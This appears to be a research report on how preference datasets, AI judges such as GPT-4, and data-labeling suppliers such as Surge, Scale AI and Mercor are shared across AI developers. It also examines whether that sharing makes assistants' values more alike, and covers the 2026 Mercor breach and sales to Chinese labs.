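Other labels may be wrong in less obvious ways. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, look for them by comparing UltraFeedback's ratings with a second set of scores, which measure how close each answer is to one written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Low agreement suggests a mislabeled example. This could catch stray 10s, but it checks one OpenAI model against another, so it would probably miss preferences the two share. The measure of agreement, cosine similarity, can also be high when the ratings and scores rank the answers differently. Ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 3 and scores of 3, 4, 5 and 5 put the answers in nearly the opposite order, but their cosine similarity is 0.93 out of 1.

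### A crowd and a judge

HH-RLHF's labels come from people who disagreed with one another, and a reward model trained on them averages over those disagreements. UltraFeedback's labels all come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 favors longer answers, that bias can affect the labels for all 64,000 prompts, and adding more labels from GPT-4 won't average it out. GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, so the dataset indirectly reflects some of the preferences of OpenAI's raters.

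UltraFeedback's rubric makes its labels less subjective, in some ways, than those of HH-RLHF's crowd workers, who had loose instructions. Another team could give the same rubric to a different judge and see which labels change, whereas nobody can ask HH-RLHF's original workers to repeat their comparisons. But UltraFeedback's labels still depend on human choices, because Cui and colleagues decided which four qualities to score, and averaging the scores gives each quality the same weight.

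Their definitions also leave gaps. In the wedding-speech example, both answers follow the instruction, and neither states anything false. "Honesty" in this rubric means that an assistant admits uncertainty, so it doesn't cover whether to be frank with a friend. The choice would depend on how GPT-4 interprets helpfulness, much as it depended on each worker's interpretation in HH-RLHF, but GPT-4 would tend to rate all similar cases the same way.

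Despite these differences, the two sources often agree. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it predicted the workers' choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF 66.7% of the time. Adding human-labeled data to the training, including HH-RLHF's own helpfulness comparisons, raised this only to 71.0%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained only on GPT-4's scores achieved about four-fifths of the better model's improvement over chance. It scored between 65% and 68% on three other datasets of human preferences. GPT-4 gave high scores to much of what Anthropic's workers preferred in a helpful answer, so developers who train on different datasets can still end up with similar reward signals.

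## Who has reused the public datasets and the AI judges behind them

Reuse of public preference data is easiest to trace among developers of open models, because they often publish what they trained on. But "trained on UltraFeedback" can mean several things. Suppose a public dataset contained the request about the wedding speech. One developer might copy the request, both replies and the label. Another might keep the request and replies but have a new judge label them. A third might keep only the request and have other models write new replies for a new judge to compare. All three could name the same dataset in their reports, though only the first would have reused its labels.

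### Who trained on what

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr-7B by reusing UltraFeedback's prompts, answers and GPT-4 ratings. They made pairs from the ratings and trained on them with DPO. They collected no human labels, and a typical training run took two to four hours on 16 chips. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times as large and learned from a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. The team also published its processed version of UltraFeedback, so anyone could download the finished pairs.

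The Allen Institute for AI took less from UltraFeedback. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the preference mix for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs, and 41,635 of them (15%) appear under UltraFeedback's name. But the highest-scoring mixes in the developers' experiments took only the prompts from UltraFeedback. A newer set of models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the original judge, rated them on UltraFeedback's four qualities. The developers made pairs from the average ratings, as Argilla had done. They also used the original GPT-4 labels in some experiments, for instance to train a general reward model.

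HelpSteer2 is a public dataset whose human labels NVIDIA obtained through the labeling company Scale AI. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a reward model on it and then used that model to train an assistant. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, included 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs in the training data for the company Skywork AI's reward models. In October 2024 NVIDIA's reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Skywork's larger model, also trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings, came next in Wang and colleagues' comparison, with 93.8.

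The following year Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from Skywork's earlier set and added pairs from more than 40 public sources.

According to a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public preference pairs and 1.4 million pairs it had collected itself. Much of the public data came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The rest covered helpfulness, harmlessness and general preferences. HH-RLHF was a well-known public source of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

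| Developer | Model | Public preference data | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Zephyr-7B | UltraFeedback, including GPT-4's ratings | DPO | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 | UltraFeedback (prompts only, in the best mixes) | DPO | *Tulu 3* |
| Tsinghua University team | UltraFeedback's own reward models | Helpfulness part of HH-RLHF | Evaluation, and training for one version | Cui and colleagues |
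| Meta | Llama 2 | About 1.5 million public pairs | Reward model | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
| NVIDIA | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | HelpSteer2, its own release | Reward model | Wang and colleagues |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | HelpSteer3, its own release | RLHF | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
| Skywork AI | Skywork-Reward | HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuardMix and Magpie | Reward model | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
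| Skywork AI | Skywork-Reward-V2 | More than 40 public sources | Reward model | Liu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Academic researchers | GRM | About 632,000 pairs from open datasets, plus Skywork's set | Reward model | Christian and colleagues |

Some newer open models rely less on ready-made labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 2, also from the Allen Institute, among the models whose developers followed UltraFeedback's general recipe. For the later OLMo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, it describes a method that needs no judge. A large and a small model from the same family answer the same prompt, and the developer assumes that the large model's answer is better.

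Melikidze and colleagues tested a version that used two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. What the larger model tends to say about a friend's bad speech becomes the chosen reply. Two developers who used the same two models this way would have the same standard for good answers without sharing a preference dataset or an AI judge.

The rubric-based and automatic rewards that DeepSeek and Z.ai now describe also leave less room for public preference labels, but an old dataset can still supply prompts, as UltraFeedback did for *MatrixReward*.

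### How one dataset turns up inside another

Skywork's first training set has 81,973 pairs from seven datasets. People labeled about 17% of them and GPT-4 labeled 10%. The remaining 73% come from the four Magpie datasets, in which Llama models wrote the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM, an open reward model from other researchers, scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

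Liu and colleagues then used ArmoRM's scores again to decide which Magpie pairs to keep. They took the top 30% of the math and coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than answers from models almost nine times as large, so they manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. Two developers who both rely on ArmoRM can therefore end up with different data if only one of them notices such a pattern.

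UltraFeedback is not one of the seven datasets, but it may have influenced Skywork's set indirectly. *Helpful or Safe?* describes ArmoRM's safety component as trained on data from outside UltraFeedback, which suggests that other components were trained on UltraFeedback. If so, ArmoRM learned partly from GPT-4's ratings before it labeled most of Skywork's pairs.

Developers can also apply their own rules to human labels. WildGuardMix, another of the seven, labels each prompt as harmful or harmless and each answer as a refusal or not. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preferences by choosing the refusal for harmful prompts and the helpful answer for harmless ones, so no one compared the two answers for tone or for how well a refusal was explained.

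For the second, much larger Skywork project, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and AI tools. Several language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar human-labeled examples, and the researchers combined the models' labels to limit the bias of any single model. At the largest scale, they kept a pair's existing label without a new check if their best reward model assigned it high confidence. Old labels could therefore remain in the new dataset, particularly where they matched the reward model's existing rankings.

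Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, filtered data in a similar way. They scored the pairs in five open datasets with one reward model, which agreed with the recorded choice on only 70–80% of pairs in four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu mix. The exception was a set of code comparisons in which the worse answer had deliberate bugs. They built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets, dropping the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the recorded choice. They also removed duplicates, because the Tulu mix overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback.

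UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tulu mix and gave better average benchmark scores for all eight models tested. This filtering probably removes many bad labels. But on a question like the wedding speech, where both answers are defensible, it would remove the choices that differ from the reward model's ranking, whichever dataset they came from. Filtering would therefore make the five sources more alike.

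Remixing can also change the judge while the dataset keeps its name. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's answers with answers from the model being trained. To make the comparison fair, PairRM, a small ranking model, labeled both sets, replacing GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 still had some influence, because one of the two answers in each UltraFeedback pair was the one it had scored highest.

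The Tulu developers took only the prompts from HelpSteer2 and other datasets. They had models write new answers and had their AI judge rate them, so the regenerated HelpSteer2 contains none of the original human judgments. *Tulu 3* reports better benchmark results from the regenerated data than from the originals.

Datasets can share prompts even when they have no pairs in common. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts and about a third of UltraFeedback's came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. UltraFeedback and the code comparisons in Djuhera and colleagues' study also both drew on the Evol-Instruct collection. Developers who train on different datasets may therefore be teaching their assistants to answer similar questions, which reflect what early ChatGPT users wanted to ask.

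Reuse of data and judges matters for experiments that compare datasets. Christian and colleagues trained some reward models on Skywork's set and others on Unified Feedback, a collection of about 850,000 preferences. They describe the two as non-overlapping, which means they have no pairs in common, but the prompts or the judges who labeled the pairs could still be the same.

Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 open reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. They took this as a sign that open preference data had stopped improving after September 2024. The count combines shared base models with similar training data, so it can't show how much either one contributes to similar scores.

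### The same judge behind different datasets

Two developers can also share judgments by having the same AI judge label new data. The table shows who or what chose between the answers in some widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the preference |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the US |
| HelpSteer2 | People working through Scale AI |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
| OffsetBias | GPT-4 |
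| Tulu 3 mix (most of it) | GPT-4o |
| Magpie sets used by Skywork | ArmoRM |
| WildGuardMix, as used by Skywork | Human labels plus Skywork's rule |

OpenAI's models supplied labels for three of these seven. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also supplied more than half of the labels in an earlier mixture of about 700,000 pairs, according to a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues.

Convenience explains some of this. Before building the Tulu mix, its developers had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained an assistant on each set of labels. The assistants' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with the smaller of two Llama judges to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The assistant trained on labels from the larger Llama judge, whose weights anyone can download, scored 57.2. They chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast at labeling in bulk.

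These results could mean that the judges agreed on most pairs, in which case developers gain little variety by choosing different judges. They could also mean that the judges disagreed about qualities the benchmarks barely measure, such as tact and candor, since most of the tests cover knowledge, math, code and following precise instructions.

### Judges that favor their own students

An AI judge may score models too highly if they have picked up its preferences by learning from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

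The leakage score compares how often a judge picks its own student with how often the rival judge picks that student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student only 40% of the time. The average of the two rates is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its student.

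| Pair of judges | Student built on Mistral 7B | Student built on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The low scores in the last row are harder to interpret than the high ones. They mean that, on balance, GPT-4o and Llama gave the students similar win rates. That would happen if neither judge was biased, but also if both had the same bias.

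The students in this experiment imitated the large models' answers, which ties them more closely to those models than learning from their labels would. Li and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices through DPO. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. If the effect were equal for both judges, each would pick its own student about 53% of the time, and the rival judge would pick that student about 47% of the time. This version is the closest to training on UltraFeedback, and it suggests that labels alone pass on a fairly weak bias, but it covers only one pair of judges and one student model.

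A related judge can show the bias too. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students that had imitated GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. Models from the same company seem to favor similar answers, especially when they are closely related. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and GPT-4o labeled the Tulu mix, so the two sets of labels may be more alike than those of two unrelated judges would be.

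The judges didn't seem to recognize their own students' answers. When asked to pick them out, they did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. Style accounted for a good part of the effect. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style without changing their content, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also weaker on math questions than on writing, so a shared judge may matter most for requests like the wedding speech, which have no single correct answer.

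Leakage can also distort the test results that developers publish. GPT-4 rated the answers Zephyr learned from and also graded the MT-Bench conversations on which Zephyr beat Llama 2, so some of that lead may come from matching GPT-4's preferences rather than from better answers. Li and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction on public leaderboards. Three versions of Vicuna, an open model they class as a student of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher where a GPT-4 model was the judge than where people voted.

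This evidence shows that an AI judge's preferences can carry over into a model through training, and that the same judge or a closely related one can detect them afterward. It doesn't directly measure whether two developers' assistants become more alike. An AI judge that helped label either developer's data is therefore poorly suited to make that comparison neutrally.

### What closed developers disclose

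Djuhera and colleagues note that the developers of most leading models do not disclose their preference pairs, often because of licensing restrictions or intellectual property concerns. The documented cases of reuse are therefore mostly open models and research projects.

Anthropic is a partial exception, because it released HH-RLHF and described the research assistants it trained on the data in 2022. Later versions of Claude could plausibly have learned from some of the same comparisons, but the 2022 paper can't show whether they did, or whether four-year-old labels would still matter alongside everything Anthropic has collected since.

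None of the research papers above documents training ChatGPT or Gemini on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. This is weak evidence that OpenAI and Google don't use these datasets, because companies might also name their data in system cards (the reports they publish alongside new models) or in the summaries of training content that the EU AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models.

OpenAI's influence on public preference datasets is much better documented than their influence on OpenAI. OpenAI's models chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, OffsetBias and most of the Tulu mix, and other developers trained on those choices. OpenAI can therefore affect other developers' reward signals without using any public preference data itself.

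## Which labeling companies supply which developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely name the companies that label their data. Outsiders learn about these suppliers mostly from their publicity and from journalists, who often name a customer without saying what it bought. Still, public accounts link two suppliers, Surge AI and Mercor, to all three developers.

### Surge AI and Scale AI

Edwin Chen started Surge AI in 2020 after a decade at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where good human-labeled data was hard to get in large amounts, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. The company's best-documented customer is Anthropic. Surge writes on its website that Anthropic tried several labeling platforms, found that they lacked expertise in language models, and came to Surge after learning of its work with "other key AI labs". The account is undated, but it describes Claude 3 as Anthropic's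 current assistant, which suggests it was written in 2024.

The same page includes praise for the 2022 research that produced HH-RLHF, but this doesn't establish Surge as the source of the dataset. Bai and colleagues describe recruiting workers through MTurk and Upwork, and Surge doesn't say when its own work began. The page links Surge to the private feedback behind Claude, but doesn't show how much of that feedback came from Surge or whether the arrangement continues.

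The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* also lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the company's customers. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, describes immense demand from OpenAI and the developers trying to catch up with it, and reports that Surge took in more than $1 billion in a year, compared with the $870 million reported for Scale AI.

In 2025 Meta invested in the labeling company Scale at a valuation of more than $29 billion, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data companies. The deal gave Scale's other customers a reason to leave, because a supplier can learn from a labeling project where a model is weak and what its developer wants it to do instead, and Meta competes with those developers. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to split from the company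 after the deal. Buteau concludes that a supplier's neutrality has become part of what it sells.

Palazzolo and Weinberg saw the deal as an enormous opportunity for Surge in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. If developers moved their orders from Scale to Surge, they may have replaced one shared supplier with another.

### Mercor and the March 2026 breach

Mercor began in 2023 with a recruiting tool and now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to evaluate and help train AI models. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The customer names come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the US technology news site The Information.

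In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, software that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. According to a blog post by ajing (2026), attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. On March 30 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts and source code. The alleged asking price for a non-exclusive copy was $1 million, less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day.

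Within days, Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly because it worried that the theft had exposed how developers build their models. The pause was still in effect in July.

The breach showed that an attack on one supplier could expose several developers at once, but the extent of the damage is uncertain. The investor Garry Tan, quoted by ajing, wrote that training data from "every major lab" was now available to China. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of the stolen material was labeled data or trade secrets and how much was information about the experts. If competitors obtained preference pairs or rubrics and trained on them, that private data would have become shared. Kannegieter expected Chinese developers to try this, but doesn't report that any succeeded.

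The table lists the documented links to developers outside China. NVIDIA is the only developer here that named its suppliers itself.

| Labeling company | Developer | Evidence | Date and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Anthropic | Company's statement | Probably 2024; current status unknown | Surge AI |
| Surge AI | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Encyclopedia entry | 2025 or later | *Surge AI* |
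| Scale AI | NVIDIA | Developer's statement | 2024, for HelpSteer2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Scale AI | Google | Press report | Google planned to leave in 2025 | Buteau |
| Scale AI | OpenAI, Microsoft | Press report | Described in July 2026 as long-standing; current status unknown | 茄子 |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | Press report | July 2026 | 茄子 |
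| Mercor | Meta | Press report | Paused in spring 2026, still paused in July | Kannegieter; 茄子 |
| AfterQuery | NVIDIA | Developer's statement | 2026, for office-work tasks | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The table lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers of both Surge and Mercor. The entries have different dates, so they don't establish that all three were buying from either company at the same time. Only the Surge–Anthropic entry specifies feedback for RLHF.

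Other well-known suppliers are missing because the reports don't link them to particular developers outside China. Kannegieter describes Turing, Mercor and Surge as companies that help developers improve their models in new fields. Handshake AI grew out of a job network for students and graduates and, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), employs about 800 experts full-time. Invisible works for AI developers too, and is also mentioned in reports about China.

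### Sales to Chinese developers

On August 5, 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter about the report by Roko's Basilisk, two data-labeling entrepreneurs supplied the figure, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore a secondhand estimate of a whole market rather than a total of known contracts.

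The figures Forbes gave for individual companies add up to about $75 million, or 15% of the estimate. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. If that quarter brought in half of its first-half revenue of $614 million, the Chinese share was about $6 million, or $25 million over a year. AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Much of the rest of the estimate would have to come from companies such as Surge, whose chief executive has traveled to China to meet developers. Surge and AfterQuery told Forbes they don't disclose customers, and Mercor declined to comment.

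Z Finance puts China's core budget for advanced training data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. That is less than the $500 million Chinese developers supposedly spend with American companies alone. The two estimates may cover different things, since the one in Forbes includes data labeling of every kind.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published its own investigation on November 11. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the investigation linked nine companies to work for Chinese developers, though the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. The most specific finding, based on data ChinaTalk had reviewed, was that Mercor had sold RL environments for software engineering to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee, without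 identifying the product.

Mercor has also published a guide to training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. Training raised the model's first-attempt success rate on 480 other tasks from 16% to 27%. The guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

According to EconoTimes, the research firm SemiAnalysis believed two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, had bought RL environments from Surge. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the improvement in Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to these environments. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* describes similar business at Appen, an older labeling company.

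| Labeling company | Chinese developer | Evidence | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Alibaba | Data reviewed by journalists | November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Mercor | Tencent | Press report, no details of purchases | August 2026 | Roko's Basilisk |
| Surge AI | Moonshot, Z.ai | Analysts' belief | Before November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| AfterQuery | Not named | Press report | August 2026 | Roko's Basilisk |
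| Appen | Not named | Press report | 2025 or later | Palazzolo |
| Turing, Invisible, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint | Not named | Press report, evidence varies | November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Scale AI | ByteDance | Press report | Scale walked away from a deal in 2024 | Roko's Basilisk |

In early December, the founders of Scale AI and Micro1, both competitors of Mercor, publicly criticized it for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian article that draws on Forbes, that the head of Mercor confirmed having such clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. That is lower than the 2% reported for the second quarter, though both figures could be right for different periods. He rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping others copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Osawa reports in *Mercor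 Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers there, including Chinese developers.

The effect on homogenization depends heavily on what Mercor sold. If Chinese developers bought examples that Mercor had first made for OpenAI or Anthropic, they would be training on some of the same private judgments as those companies. New tasks written by some of the same experts would link the developers' training data much more loosely.

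Most Chinese data work probably still has no American supplier. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) found that China and the United States largely rely on separate data annotation systems, and the reports of 2026 don't overturn that finding. Alibaba and ByteDance now run their own platforms, Siriser and Xpert, which pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

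Chinese developers may come to share domestic suppliers. In September 2026 the data company UniPat, less than a year old, was raising about $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, according to 硅星人. The deal would give two rivals a stake in the same supplier, unlike Meta's investment in Scale, which gave Meta's rivals a reason to stop using Scale.

### How concentrated the market is

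Mercor depends heavily on a few customers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind assistants). The company expects these developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells to banks and other large businesses.

The 91% is a share of Mercor's income. Homogenization depends instead on how much of each developer's data comes from Mercor, which can be roughly guessed from spending. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put spending on data annotation at about $1 billion a year for each leading developer. If five developers spent that much, the total would be $5 billion, and Mercor's income from model developers, doubled to cover a full year, would be about a fifth of it. But Hovde's figure is from September 2025, and spending has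 probably grown since then. Some of Mercor's income also comes from smaller developers.

The labeling companies keep only part of their revenue. Mercor, for example, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, so two customers could buy large amounts of work from Mercor without sharing many raters.

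Some developers, including Anthropic, have tried many different labeling startups, according to Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*. Palazzolo doubts that these startups have much to protect them from competitors. New suppliers can grow quickly. AfterQuery was worth $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly $3.2 billion by September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

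Lists of suppliers can also miss overlap, because two developers could hire different companies and still get labels from the same subcontractor. Z Finance describes Chinese orders that pass through several layers of subcontractors. A developer that places such an order may not know who made the judgments it bought. In one example, an order worth 5 million yuan ended up paying between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item, with careful labeling for the first 5% of the data and padding for the rest.

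### What the companies sell

Of the products that labeling companies sell, custom preference data is the most similar to HH-RLHF. Two developers that order it from the same company may share some raters, but each can set its own guidelines.

Companies also sell rubrics written by professionals, such as a lawyer's criteria for a sound contract review. A developer that orders its own rubric can set or change the weights, but a ready-made rubric comes with set weights, so every buyer who uses it unchanged rewards the same balance of qualities.

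Labeling companies build imitations of programs such as Excel and Salesforce for use as RL environments. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, copying existing websites for this purpose takes a lot of routine engineering, and developers have outsourced much of it because doing it themselves is slow. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes buyers who keep more control by having their own environments and asking suppliers to fill a standard package with tools, rubrics and reward functions. Two such buyers could use the same supplier and still train their models in quite different environments.

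Several developers can buy the same ready-made dataset, with the same examples and judgments. These datasets are like UltraFeedback but private, so outsiders can't inspect them or find out who uses them. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers may also adapt or reuse environments. An environment sold unchanged to two developers gives both the same tasks and rewards.

The reports differ on where ready-made datasets come from. EconoTimes says that Forbes described standardized datasets that suppliers can offer to several buyers. Roko's Basilisk goes further in one passage, describing a dataset "built for one lab and then resold". Elsewhere it says that suppliers develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use them to make a standard package. Resale would give the original customer's data to its competitors, whereas reusing the methods would give competitors new data that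 may still reflect the original customer's ideas about good work, for instance in how a rubric divides its points.

Z Finance describes another kind of package on the Chinese market, in which some data companies create a benchmark and also sell training data from the same source as the test questions. Developers who buy the same package could all improve on that benchmark, which would make their models look more alike on the test than they are in other situations.

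### Exclusivity

Whether a dataset stays with one developer depends partly on whether the contract is exclusive, meaning that the supplier can't sell the same data to anyone else. Developers seldom publish these terms. 硅星人 mentions reports of exclusive buyouts in China, which suggests that buyers there can't assume exclusivity.

A supplier would rather sell a dataset twice because it pays the experts only once. Suppose it pays them $2 million to make a dataset and sells it for $3 million, which is close to Mercor's ratio of contractor pay to revenue. If a second developer buys a copy for $1 million, the supplier's gross profit doubles to $2 million. To prevent that sale, the first buyer would have to offer about $1 million more, or about $3 million more if three other developers wanted copies. Roko's Basilisk reports that ready-made datasets bring suppliers their best margins.

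Even an exclusive contract may cover only the finished data. Unless it also restricts the supplier's staff and methods, the same experts can write similar tasks for a competitor the next month. The supplier may also own more than the buyer expects. Novaknown reports that Siriser and Xpert keep broad rights to reuse professionals' work commercially. But the two platforms belong to Alibaba and ByteDance, which have an obvious reason to keep the best material from each other.

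### Why a common supplier for coding says little about values

Several of the reported sales to Chinese developers involve RL environments. The most specific one, from Mercor to Alibaba, is for software engineering. Coding environments usually use automatic tests to check whether a program works. Two developers who buy the same environment will both reward working programs, but they would have done that anyway. The purchase is therefore almost no evidence of whether their assistants would favor tact or candor in the wedding-speech example.

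Coding tasks can still involve judgments about behavior. An environment might deduct points when a model deletes files without asking, much as NVIDIA's tasks limit the reward when a model causes side effects that nobody requested. Developers who use the same environment could teach their models similar caution. Confirming this would require seeing the reward rules, which a customer list doesn't contain.

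Surge's work for Anthropic is more relevant to an assistant's values because it involved feedback for RLHF. If OpenAI or Google bought the same kind of feedback from Surge, the raters' shared tastes could have influenced more than one assistant.

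## Who the raters are and whose instructions they follow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reportedly bought data from Surge AI. This may make their labels more alike, depending on the habits of Surge's raters and how much each customer's guidelines allow those habits to affect the ratings.

### From crowd workers to professionals

In 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI used very different groups of raters. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset came from a small group of mostly white workers in the United States. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey published in OpenAI's 2022 paper on the model, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

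Labeling companies have since moved toward recruiting professionals, and the numbers they publish are partly advertising. Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to Josh Dzieza's 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine. Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists. One job ad was for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". A law degree helps a rater judge a contract, but it hardly predicts whether that rater would prefer a tactful or a candid response about a friend's wedding speech.

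Pay varies widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists. The 160 US data workers surveyed for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The study includes people who rate search results for Google, so it covers a different part of the market from Mercor's lawyers. Futurism notes that many other data workers live in poorer countries, such as the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya and India.

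Dzieza spoke with more than 30 workers and found that the companies recruit heavily among educated people who can't get enough work in their own fields. Raters at competing companies may therefore have more in common than their job titles suggest. Hiring more raters doesn't necessarily help, because a habit that most of them share would still show up in the labels. This applies even to a project as large as one Mercor ran for Meta, which involved tagging Instagram videos and had about 5,000 people working on it.

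### Working for "the client"

Katya, a former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed under a pseudonym, wrote prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria for Mercor. On her next project, she judged chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Managers on the first project called the customer only "the client". Projects have code names, and workers who find out who the customer is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some worry so much about breaking this rule that they disguise the code names too, writing "Poe" in public forums for a project called "Raven".

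Raters who join a new project or platform may still be working for the same customer or employer. When Mercor ended the Instagram project, it invited the same workers to another one, Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. According to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*, journalists reported in 2023 that Surge appeared to own several platforms under other names, including DataAnnotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid.

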